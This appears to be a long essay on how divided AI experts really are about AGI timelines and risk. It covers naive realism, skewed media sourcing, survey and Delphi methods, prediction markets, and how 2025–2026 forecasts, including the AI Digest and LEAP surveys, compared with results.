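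All three groups expected the gap between liberals and conservatives to be at least four times as large as it was. Conservatives on average leaned slightly against the pursuers, as liberals did, but all three groups expected conservatives to lean against Griffith. Both the conservatives and the other students expected the average conservative to be more extreme than any of the 20 conservatives actually was.

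Partisan hostility can't be the whole explanation, because conservatives misjudged other conservatives and the neutral students made the largest error. Robinson and colleagues attribute the effect to "naive realism", the belief that one sees the facts as they are while ideology distorts what other people see. The students said that ideology had influenced other people's answers more than their own, so each could feel more reasonable than the rest of the group.

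AI researchers might also make this mistake about each other, even when they are unsure about the same things. Someone who works at a laboratory might think, "I've looked at the evidence and I'm unsure, but the academics just hate big companies." An academic might think that laboratory staff believe whatever would raise the value of their share options.

The experiment was small, and all the students came from one university. Some may also have pictured a stereotypical conservative when the researchers asked about the average one. But McCracken and McGlone found the same pattern in opinions about unmarried couples who live together (*Naive Realism in the Unmarried Cohabitation Controversy in the United States*). Van Boven, Judd and Sherman (2012) also cite a long series of studies in which people exaggerated how polarised others were.

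Opponents don't always exaggerate their differences, though. In their other study, Robinson and colleagues asked students about the effects of restricting abortion. Fifty-seven percent of those strongly against abortion expected that most unwanted babies would be adopted, compared with 12% of those strongly in favour of abortion rights. This gap was slightly larger than either side had predicted.

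Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI experts, and the evidence from their attempts to work together is mixed. At the 2025 workshop that led to the joint essay, Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen were surprised that they couldn't find strong near-term disagreements, which suggests they had overestimated the gap. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, opponents learned to summarise each other's arguments well, and their final estimates of existential risk still differed by a factor of more than 160. Those were the participants' own estimates, so false polarisation can't explain the difference.

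### How typical views drop out of the debate

News organisations repeatedly quote a few prominent people. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often major news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited academic AI researchers in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, up to September 2019. Ten people received 77% of the mentions in Britain, and ten received 70% in the United States. More than half of each group had never been mentioned.

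The Institute found no significant relationship between citations and mentions, so scientific standing didn't explain who got the attention. Ties to industry were a much better predictor, as the 16% of researchers who had them received 65% of the mentions. Companies employ publicists, and reporters on a deadline go back to people who have given them good quotes before. One British journalist admitted that when reporters find someone who speaks well, "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long". But companies also hire researchers who are already famous, so the ties may partly be a result of the attention.

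These figures are old, and they don't show that the people quoted disagreed more than their colleagues. If ten people who all held the same view got most of the coverage, the field would look more united than it is. Concentrating coverage on a few people exaggerates division only if those people hold unusually strong or opposed views, either because famous experts tend to or because journalists choose people who do.

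Journalists have a reason to choose debate guests with extreme views, because large disagreements make more interesting broadcasts. Suppose researchers' dates for AGI are spread evenly from 2030 to 2060. Two researchers picked at random will differ by ten years on average, but a producer who invites those with the earliest and latest dates gets a difference of 30 years. Viewers may then take the two guests to represent two halves of the field.

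Researchers also introduce the subject by contrasting extreme views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) opens with Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Both estimates are real, but readers can't tell from them whether most experts are near one end or somewhere in the middle.

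Many researchers would be hard to place on either side of such a debate because they agree with parts of both. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21% were simply positive, and about 10% were sceptical. The mixed view was about half as common among the public, at 21%.

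An analysis of AI reporting in The New York Times, published by Tech Policy Press, found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. It also found that the newspaper typically presented academics and people from nonprofits as sceptics or contrarians, regardless of what they said.

Headlines leave out the conditions and definitions behind a finding. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use and 5% who named hype. The question allowed only one answer, so the result doesn't show that the other 97% are unworried about extinction. A researcher who thinks that AI has a 10% chance of ending civilisation could still worry most about criminals using it next year. The 2022 survey of NLP researchers asked about plausibility instead,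 and 36% agreed that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

O'Donovan and colleagues take the 3% as a sign that researchers see AI as "normal technology", which is more than the question can support. Their broader complaint, quoted in Tech Brew (2025), is that the range of opinion among researchers is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". They also say that those closest to a new technology are usually less certain about it than people one step removed.

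AI companies and their critics often have something to gain from certainty. A company raising billions of dollars does better with "AGI by 2028" than with "perhaps 2028, perhaps 2050". In the newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, the tone was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. Critics also have reasons to simplify, since "it's all a bubble" will sell more books than "it's useful but slow", but there is less evidence that they do so. These incentives don't prove that anyone is insincere, since people who already hold strong views are more likely to found AI companies or become full-time critics.

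### Laboratory leaders and the typical expert

When LEAP published its first results in late 2025, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* set them against forecasts by four technology leaders:

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Late 2024 | AI will be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, and "100%" more intelligent than all humans combined by 2030. |
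| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | AI will be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. |
| Sam Altman | 2025 | AGI will "probably get developed" before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 2025 | Superintelligence is "in sight". |

The headline is broadly right. Even in 2026, after forecast dates had moved earlier, the LEAP experts' median forecasts implied only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while Altman considered it likely by 2029. But some of the gap may come from differences in definition. LEAP compares AI with strong professionals in each occupation, while Amodei compared it with "almost all humans", which is a lower standard for skilled work. Zuckerberg's forecast has no date, so it doesn't strictly conflict with anyone's.

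Gizmodo made the disagreement look more clear-cut than it was. It reported that experts gave "the tech leaders' timeline" a 23% chance, but the experts were considering LEAP's rapid scenario for 2030. That scenario includes prize-worthy novels and new cures for cancer, neither of which appears in any of the four forecasts quoted in the article. The 23% was the average share of panelists whom experts expected to pick that scenario in 2030, not a probability.

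The article contains much of what its headline leaves out. Further down, it reports that the experts expected AI to be the "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, so the typical expert was not a sceptic about AI's importance. It also reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, had called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and that Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, had compared the excitement about AGI to "hypnosis", so big technology companies were not all on one side.

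### What if the outliers have the power?

One objection is that typical experts don't decide what gets built. Zuckerberg directs billions of dollars of Meta's money based on his belief in superintelligence. On the other side, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined more than 100,000 people in signing an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Journalists didn't invent these people's views. If the most influential people in a field hold outlying opinions, an accurate account of the field's effect on the world has to cover those opinions at length.

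This is a good argument for quoting them, but how much weight their views deserve depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose 97 experts expect AGI in 2045 and the heads of three laboratories expect it in 2028. An electricity company that needs to know how many data centres those laboratories will try to build should listen to the three. A student deciding whether to train as a lawyer needs to know whether the laboratories will succeed, and controlling a budget is not in itself evidence that they will. The three may have seen unreleased models, which would be evidence, and their spending may bring AGI forward, but the other 97 can also take that spending into account.

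The influential minority is also a poor guide to how the field is divided. The two sides in this example do differ by 17 years, but one of them has only a handful of people. A reader who sees one laboratory head quoted against one professor will probably imagine two camps of similar size.

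## How can agreement among experts be measured?

Researchers can measure how divided experts are in several ways, and each can make a group look more united or more divided than it is.

### Polls and repeated panels

In a one-off poll, researchers draw up a list of experts, ask them the same questions and publish the answers. A large poll can pick up views that journalists never quote. But the answers depend heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues found that asking about tasks and asking about occupations produced dates 69 years apart.

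Polls are also hard to compare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND of the main ways of forecasting AGI, criticizes surveys and forecasting sites for defining AGI differently and calls for standard question formats. It also points out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the first is predicting what a system will be able to do and the second is predicting its effect on the economy.

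Their own review contains two mistakes of the kind they warn about. They describe HLMI in the survey by Grace and colleagues as AI that matches a typical person in most professions. That definition comes from an older survey. Grace and colleagues set a much higher standard, asking about AI that does *every* task better and more cheaply than people. The second mistake is the claim that FAOL requires economic deployment, when Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider only what was feasible. AI models drafted most of the review's text, and the human researchers who checked it missed both errors.

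A repeated panel, such as LEAP, asks the same people the same question more than once, so it can show who changed their mind and in which direction. However, spending most of an hour each month making forecasts about AI may gradually lead panelists to think differently from colleagues who don't. Words can also change meaning between rounds. "Current AI approaches" covered less in 2024 than it does now, so an expert could give a new answer without changing any belief about what a particular method can do.

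### The Delphi method

The Delphi method lets experts respond to one another without knowing who said what. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early experiment with it in 1963, and medical researchers now often use it to write guidance for doctors. A typical study has four steps:

1. Each expert rates a list of statements alone, usually on a five-point scale, and gives reasons.
2. The organisers send everyone a summary of the ratings and reasons, without names.
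3. The experts rate the statements again and may change their answers.
4. The organisers repeat this until the answers settle or the planned number of rounds is over.

Anonymity lets a PhD student contradict a famous professor without risk. The repeated rounds help show which disagreements end once people hear each other's reasons. But some people will move towards the majority simply because it is the majority, so the last round can overstate how many were persuaded.

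Agreement can also rise because dissenters leave the panel. Suppose 12 of 20 experts (60%) accept a statement in the first round. If five of the eight dissenters then drop out and nobody changes their mind, agreement rises to 12 of 15 (80%). Online panels do lose people. In the experiment described in *Conducting Online Expert panels*, 91 of the 119 people invited took part in the first phase, and 56 posted comments in the second.

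Researchers disagree about how much agreement makes a consensus. *Expert consensus on endoscopic papillectomy using a Delphi process*, a study of a surgical procedure, required 70%. *Building consensus on interactions between population health researchers and the food industry* required 80%. *Diagnosis, Treatment and Long-Term Management of Vitamin B12 Deficiency in Adults* required only that the whole margin of error lie above 50%. If 75% of a large panel said that AGI needs further breakthroughs, this would be a consensus under the 70% and 50% rules but not under the 80% rule. Organisers who choose the threshold after seeing the answers can therefore decide whether to report a consensus.

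### One statement, thousands of scientists

Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, wants to ask thousands of scientists about a single statement, in a survey that takes ten seconds. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial from June 2023. Scientists at most of the 30 institutions involved received the survey in an email from a local colleague. Respondents rated the statement that science had put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19, choosing one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

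Of the 20,085 scientists invited, 6,807 answered, a response rate of 34%. The similar surveys that Vickers and colleagues list had rates between 7% and 25%. Agreement was 93.2%, which seems low for something so well established. Some respondents may have thought that science should never put anything beyond doubt, and others may have clicked carelessly. Vickers and colleagues therefore treat 93% as a baseline, so a later statement with about the same score would count as a solid consensus.

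Even here, wording had a large effect on agreement. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research body, only 78% agreed. When the researchers asked again with a Spanish sentence saying that scientific evidence *shows* that a virus causes COVID-19, 142 of 143 respondents agreed. Scientists in Argentina had probably objected to the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" rather than to the claim that a virus causes the disease.

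The score also depends on whether researchers include neutral answers, and whether they give "strongly" answers the same weight as the others or twice as much. Suppose 100 experts respond to a statement about AI, and 50 strongly agree, 20 agree, 20 are neutral, 5 disagree and 5 strongly disagree.

| | Neutral answers included | Neutral answers ignored |
|---|---|---|
| All answers count equally | 70% | 88% |
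| "Strongly" answers count double | 77% | 89% |

A newspaper could accurately report any of these figures as the level of agreement.

The method would need changes before anyone used it on AI. Vickers and colleagues invited only academics, partly because company scientists' email addresses are rarely public, but much of the leading work on AI happens in companies. Responses to a single statement also don't show what respondents take its words to mean. The historian of science Gregory Radick told Coda Story that "much is lost" when scientific knowledge becomes an answer to a yes-or-no question. A yes-or-no answer to "AGI will arrive within 20 years" would leave out when the respondent expects AGI and how they define it.

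### Statements that experts write together

Experts who write a statement together can clear up misunderstandings as they go, and may find wording that no survey designer would have thought of. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* groups did both in their joint essay. But co-authors can reach agreement by making a sentence vaguer, and readers never see the sentences that a co-author rejected.

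Hunt Lab's *Expert Panel Participants' Portal* describes a procedure that would help measure agreement. Panelists answer a survey, and the organisers look for groups who gave similar answers and draft wording for what members of each of the larger groups agree on. The panelists discuss the drafts for a week and then vote, and only wording that a clear majority endorses goes into the final statement. If the organisers also published the votes on the rejected wording, readers could see where agreement ended.

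We can't tell what share of experts agree with an open letter from the number of signatures alone. Vickers and colleagues calculate that if the world has 10 million scientists, 1,000 dissenters are compatible with a 99.99% consensus. Similarly, 1,337 laboratory employees signed the statement on pacing AI, but we can't tell how typical they are without knowing how many of their colleagues read it and declined to sign.

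### Bets and prediction markets

Two people who want to bet on AI need an operational definition to tell who has won. If they look hard for a bet that both want to take and can't find one, they may disagree less than they thought, or they may just dislike gambling.

In a prediction market, many people bet by trading a contract that pays, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 40%. Sites such as Metaculus instead combine people's forecasts and score them for accuracy. Sarma and colleagues note that these methods react to news faster than yearly surveys and have a good record on precise, short-term questions. In 2020, Metaculus's forecast for the arrival of AGI was about 2070, and by early 2026 it had moved to about 2033.

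A prediction market's price doesn't show whether traders agree. It could be 40 cents because everyone thinks the chance is 40%, or because half think it is 10% and half think it is 70%. Sarma and colleagues also warn that people with a stake in AI companies could move prices when few others are trading. And because prediction markets need questions that somebody can settle, they tend to use a definition of AGI that is narrower and easier to meet than the ones in surveys, which makes their forecast dates earlier.

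Prices are especially hard to interpret when the event is decades away. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2050 if AGI has arrived by then, and traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere. At the end of 2026, even someone certain of winning should pay only about 31 cents, because 31 cents invested at 5% will grow to $1 in 24 years. A reader who took that price as a probability would wrongly conclude that the trader saw only a 31% chance of AGI by 2050. Prices are also hard to interpret for a bet that AI will wipe out humanity, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

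### What a median leaves out

News reports of a survey usually give the median, but a median can't show whether experts agree. Suppose that three panels of ten experts give these dates for AGI:

- **Clustered:** 2046, 2048, 2049, 2049, 2050, 2050, 2051, 2051, 2052, 2054
- **Split:** 2039, 2040, 2040, 2041, 2042, 2058, 2059, 2060, 2060, 2061
- **Evenly spread:** 2032, 2036, 2040, 2044, 2048, 2052, 2056, 2060, 2064, 2068

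| | Clustered | Split | Evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 |
| Middle half of the dates | 2049 to 2051 | 2040 to 2060 | 2040 to 2060 |
| Standard deviation | 2.1 years | 9.7 years | 11.5 years |
| Experts within five years of the median | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Longest gap between neighbouring dates | 2 years | 16 years | 4 years |

All three panels would produce the headline "Experts expect AGI in 2050", although nobody on the split panel expects it within seven years of 2050. The middle half and the standard deviation both distinguish the clustered panel from the split one. But neither measure reveals the two camps, because the evenly spread panel has the same middle half as the split panel and a larger standard deviation. The last two rows reveal the camps, and so would a chart with a dot for each expert. With hundreds of experts there would be few empty gaps, so researchers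 would look for two peaks in the chart.

Similar medians can also hide disagreement within groups. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares forecasts from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. The experts still disagreed widely, mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it would arrive.

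Sarma and colleagues say that the range of AGI forecasts has narrowed, with optimists and pessimists moving closer together. But the medians in their review show only that forecasts have moved earlier, which can happen without the range narrowing.

### LEAP's "rapid progress" question

LEAP's best-known result shows how a survey can go wrong even when its designers define terms very carefully. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress through 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario. When Murphy and colleagues first published the results, on 10 November 2025, they reported this as a 23% *chance* that the world would be closest to that scenario.

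Readers objected online later that month. One compared the figure with an election forecast, in which a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a much higher than 55% chance of winning. A co-author initially defended calling the figures probabilities. The institute then corrected the wording, and the paper now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

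The two quantities can be far apart. If the only uncertainty is whether progress turns out to be rapid, a panelist's best prediction is:

expected share = (chance of rapid progress × share who would choose "rapid" if it happened) + (chance of no rapid progress × share who would choose "rapid" anyway)

Mei thinks rapid progress is unlikely but expects the panel to be easily impressed. Omar thinks it much more likely but expects the panel to be hard to convince:

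| | Mei | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 40% |
| Share who would choose "rapid" if it happened | 95% | 50% |
| Share who would choose "rapid" if it didn't | 15% | 5% |
| Expected share | 9.5% + 13.5% = 23% | 20% + 3% = 23% |

Mei and Omar both answer 23%, though Omar thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as Mei does. A third panelist, Ruth, could also answer 23% while giving rapid progress no chance, if she were sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will mistake it for rapid.

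The institute asked the question this way so that the organisers could score the predictions and reward accurate ones. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the organisers can count votes. But we can't infer from the corrected wording what respondents had in mind. The description of the scenarios ran to several pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted answering with a probability. The 23% is probably an average of predicted shares and probabilities, in unknown proportions.

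Another problem was that even in the slow scenario, AI could do roughly half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load the dishwasher in some homes. A panelist who expected much less progress still had to predict votes for the same three options, so the results can't distinguish the slow scenario from one in which AI barely improves.

This was one of 18 questions, and most of LEAP's findings don't depend on it. In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for dates for a rapid scenario. Its AGI question in that wave also asked for the *probability* that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The organisers can score that answer too, and the wording makes clear that it is a probability.

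### Who is invited and who answers

A survey can misrepresent experts' views if it invites an unrepresentative group, or if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Vickers and colleagues found signs of the second problem in their own trial. Agreement was 95.2% among the first 4,505 answers but 93.2% overall, which means about 89% of the later respondents agreed. People who needed a reminder were less likely to accept the statement, and people who never replied may have been even less likely to.

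In principle, a survey can badly mismeasure agreement when many people don't answer. The scientists who answered and agreed were 32% of everyone invited. True agreement would have been 32% if everyone who didn't answer disagreed, and 98% if they all agreed. Neither extreme is plausible for a question about COVID-19, but it is much harder to guess what the people who didn't answer think on a disputed question about AI.

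Only about 7% of the people on LEAP's original list completed a survey, but those who join mostly keep answering. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had responses from 277 experts, about four-fifths of the panel's eventual 339. The response rate was about 88% for economists and 75% for people from industry, so industry experts, who have the most direct knowledge of new models, were the most likely to be missing.

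The mix of professions can decide the result if the professions disagree. Suppose that 70% of company researchers and 20% of academics think current methods are enough for AGI:

| Who answers | Share who think current methods are enough |
|---|---|
| 80% academics, 20% company researchers | 16% + 14% = 30% |
| 30% academics, 70% company researchers | 6% + 49% = 55% |

The first survey would produce the headline "Most experts doubt current methods" and the second "Most experts trust current methods", even though no individual's opinion differs between them. About two-thirds of the respondents to the AAAI survey were academics, so its 76% figure might have been lower if more company staff had responded.

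The mix of professions matters less if they hold similar views, as those in LEAP seem to. Its organisers made 408 comparisons between pairs of professions and found statistically significant differences in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. But nobody knows in advance whether a new question will divide the professions, and there is no correct ratio of professors to engineers. Reporting each group separately is safer than choosing a ratio and publishing one number.

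### A survey that could test Brown's claim

No existing survey tests the whole of Noam Brown's claim that leading researchers mostly agree and that public debate makes them look more divided than they are. Such a survey would need separate random samples of academics, staff at the leading AI companies, economists and professional forecasters. In each company, a colleague could send the invitations, as in Vickers's trial. Anyone who ignored the full survey would get a single ten-second question from it, which would help show whether the people who didn't answer think differently.

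Respondents would answer four sets of questions:

1. **A date for AGI.** A random quarter would use their own meaning of the word and then write it down. The others would each get one of three published definitions, such as LEAP's, METR's or that of Hendrycks and colleagues.
2. **Dates for events that don't depend on the word "AGI".** For example, an AI prepares a year's accounts for a firm with 50 employees, and an independent auditor passes them without corrections. Or a leading AI company runs its research for three months without a person choosing any of the experiments. Or robots clean more than half of the hotel rooms in the United States.
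3. **Probabilities.** For AGI and for each event, respondents would give the chance that it happens by 2100 and, if it does, the years by which it is 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have happened.
4. **Guesses about other experts.** Respondents would guess what percentage of the experts expect AGI before 2035, between 2035 and 2055, and later or never. Journalists and members of the public would make the same guess.

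The organisers should test the wording on a small group first. Baret describes an OECD project on AI's capabilities in which researchers had to work out how to frame a task so that all the experts would understand it the same way. The format of an answer can matter as much as the question. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

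The first set of questions would show how much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "AGI". If the variance of the AGI dates were 150 among people using their own definitions and averaged 100 across groups that each shared a definition, differences in meaning would account for about a third of the variance. The survey needs several definitions because a demanding one leads to later dates, which tend to be more spread out.

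The probabilities would show how much two experts' forecasts overlap. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2035, 30% between 2035 and 2055, and 20% later or never. Another gives 20%, 30% and 50%. Adding up the smaller number for each period gives 20% + 30% + 20%, so their forecasts overlap by 70%. Very unsure experts overlap with almost everyone, so the organisers should also report how much of the total variance comes from disagreement, as LEAP does.

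The guesses would test the claim about public debate. If 60% of experts chose the middle period, but the typical member of the public guessed that only 10% did and that the rest were divided between the two ends, the public would be imagining two camps that don't exist. The organisers should publish individual guesses as well as the average, because the average was ambiguous in the 2022 survey of NLP researchers.

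Before sending out the survey, the organisers would publish what they would count as success and failure:

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Most leading researchers expect AGI within about 20 years | More than half give it at least a 50% chance by 2045 under all three definitions | Fewer than half do so under all three |
| Differing definitions explain part of the conflict | Dates are closer together among people who share a definition | Dates are just as far apart |
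| Public debate exaggerates the division | Most of the public put too few experts in the middle period | Most guess about right or put too many there |

A mixed result on the first row would mean that the claim holds for some meanings of "AGI" and not for others. If the organisers asked the same people the same questions a year later, they could also see whether individual forecasts had moved closer together.

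## Does agreement among experts mean that they are right?

Experts who agree in a survey can still be wrong, and the only way to find out is to compare their forecasts with what happens. Nobody can check a forecast of AGI in 2050 yet, but forecasters have also predicted what AI would do in 2025 and 2026, and many of those results are now known.

### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter or X, and 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would have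 extremely bad results, such as human extinction.

| What they forecast | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
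| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at the current rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, though for FrontierMath this was partly luck, because two errors partly cancelled out. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

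The respondents underestimated revenue by about half. The survey had given them an outdated starting value, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many of them also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8 times, and even tripling the correct starting value gives only $19.2 billion.

They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

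About a third of the respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For RE-Bench, 87% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. All 111 revenue ranges were checked against the same number, so they don't count as 111 separate tests of judgement. If revenue growth surprised one forecaster, it was likely to surprise the others too.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to give more aggressive benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, with an average score of 0.059 against −0.014. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good at forecasting, chance would produce a difference at least this large 39% of the time.

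The AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, wrote that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively indicate" that HLMI is on track for 2030. The qualifier "naively" matters because people who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks just as well. Someone can expect both high scores and a long wait for HLMI if they think high scores reveal little about useful work. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil as someone whose later dates came partly from this view. We can't tell from the 2025 results whether people with this view or people who expect HLMI sooner have the better date.

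### Where typical experts were too slow

LEAP's experts are more senior and expected slower progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

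The programming miss is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. Not all the forecasts were too slow, since a quarter of superforecasters had expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

Experts made a more important forecasting error about the Millennium Prize Problems. Murphy and colleagues report that in the LEAP survey that closed on 15 September 2025, the median expert gave AI only a 20% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

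On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Scientific American reported that it was only the second of the seven problems to be solved. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute as a test of whether researchers can trust AI companies with unpublished work. The dispute doesn't affect the answer to LEAP's question, because substantial help from AI also counted.

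A single event can't prove a 20% forecast wrong, because things with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. The miss looks worse because the solution came in the first year. If the chance was the same every year, the median expert's 20% by the end of 2030 implies a first-year chance of about 4%. An expert who gave 50% would have put it at about 12%. The solution was therefore about three times as likely on the second expert's view, which is a good reason to trust that expert more about mathematics, but far from proof.

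LEAP's experts did not predict unusually slow progress. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answered a similar question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), and their median date was December 2035. That question set a higher standard than LEAP's, because the AI had to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the result.

### A prediction that both sides got wrong

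In a joint essay (Kapoor and colleagues, November 2025), the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* groups predicted that in early 2029 AIs would probably "not be able to independently discover new science". The Navier–Stokes result came ten months after the essay was published.

Whether the result refutes their prediction depends partly on what "independently" means. According to OpenAI's account, which the blogger Simon Willison quotes, staff heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Its agents found the solution about 88 hours after the first of them started, and checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours. People chose the problem, so if AI must also choose the question to count as independent, the prediction still stands.

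That would be a strange standard, since a PhD student who solves a problem set by a supervisor has still discovered something. The credit dispute is a better reason for doubt, because the discovery would have been less independent if the agents had depended on ideas from Buckmaster's unpublished work.

The other word is "science". If it includes mathematics, there were several more discoveries in 2026. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* mentions an OpenAI model's solution to a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. It also reports that Alpöge used one of Anthropic's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra. If "science" means finding out how the physical world works, the prediction looks much more accurate. When Welleck tested AI agents on research ideas from national laboratories, none of the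 agents' 135 papers met all the conditions.

People can easily defend almost any forecast after the event by narrowing what its words meant. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even very sceptical academic computer scientists would have named AI solving Millennium Prize Problems as a sign that it was time to panic. He now objects to a "neverending shell game", in which people deny that AI will do something and then, once it has, say that they never doubted it.

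Most readers in 2025 would probably have counted solving a Millennium Prize Problem as discovering new science. In that ordinary sense, both groups were wrong about mathematics, with more than two years to spare. They had said "probably", and *AI 2027* accepted the wider statement "only barely". But the two groups disagreed about most things, so a reader could reasonably have treated anything they both accepted as reliable.

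### What this means for AGI dates

A missed forecast should change a person's AGI date only if the date depended on it. Suppose that Nadia and Paul both expected AGI in 2050. Nadia thought that AI would need decades to master hard reasoning, so what AI did in mathematics in 2026 removes much of the reason for her date. Paul thought that AI would reason brilliantly but learn new jobs badly. He has little reason to change his date, because the Navier–Stokes agents didn't have to learn a job.

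Most of the clearest misses concern problems whose answers a computer can check, which suit today's training methods. LEAP's definition of AGI also covers office work that is harder to judge. LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 in April and May 2026, before the Navier–Stokes result, so some of them may since have reacted as Nadia would.

The revenue miss is harder for Paul to dismiss, though heavy spending by software companies could explain much of it.

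Forecasts of faster progress have a mixed record too. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events. They found that OpenAI's revenue had slightly beaten the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the 85% they had predicted. Overall, they estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

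They used the 65% pace to estimate a new date. The scenario, published in April 2025, reaches superintelligence about 32 months later, at the end of 2027. At 65% of the pace, that would take 49 months, until about May 2029. This date depends on how they combined the predictions. They first averaged within categories such as revenue, but the median of the individual predictions was 84% of the pace, which gives mid-2028. They also assumed at first that the pace would stay the same, and when they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the date moved to about mid-2030.

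Neither superforecasters nor subject experts have clearly been more accurate in the past. In 2022, members of both groups, 169 people in all, forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups equally accurate overall.

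### How forecasters changed their minds in 2026

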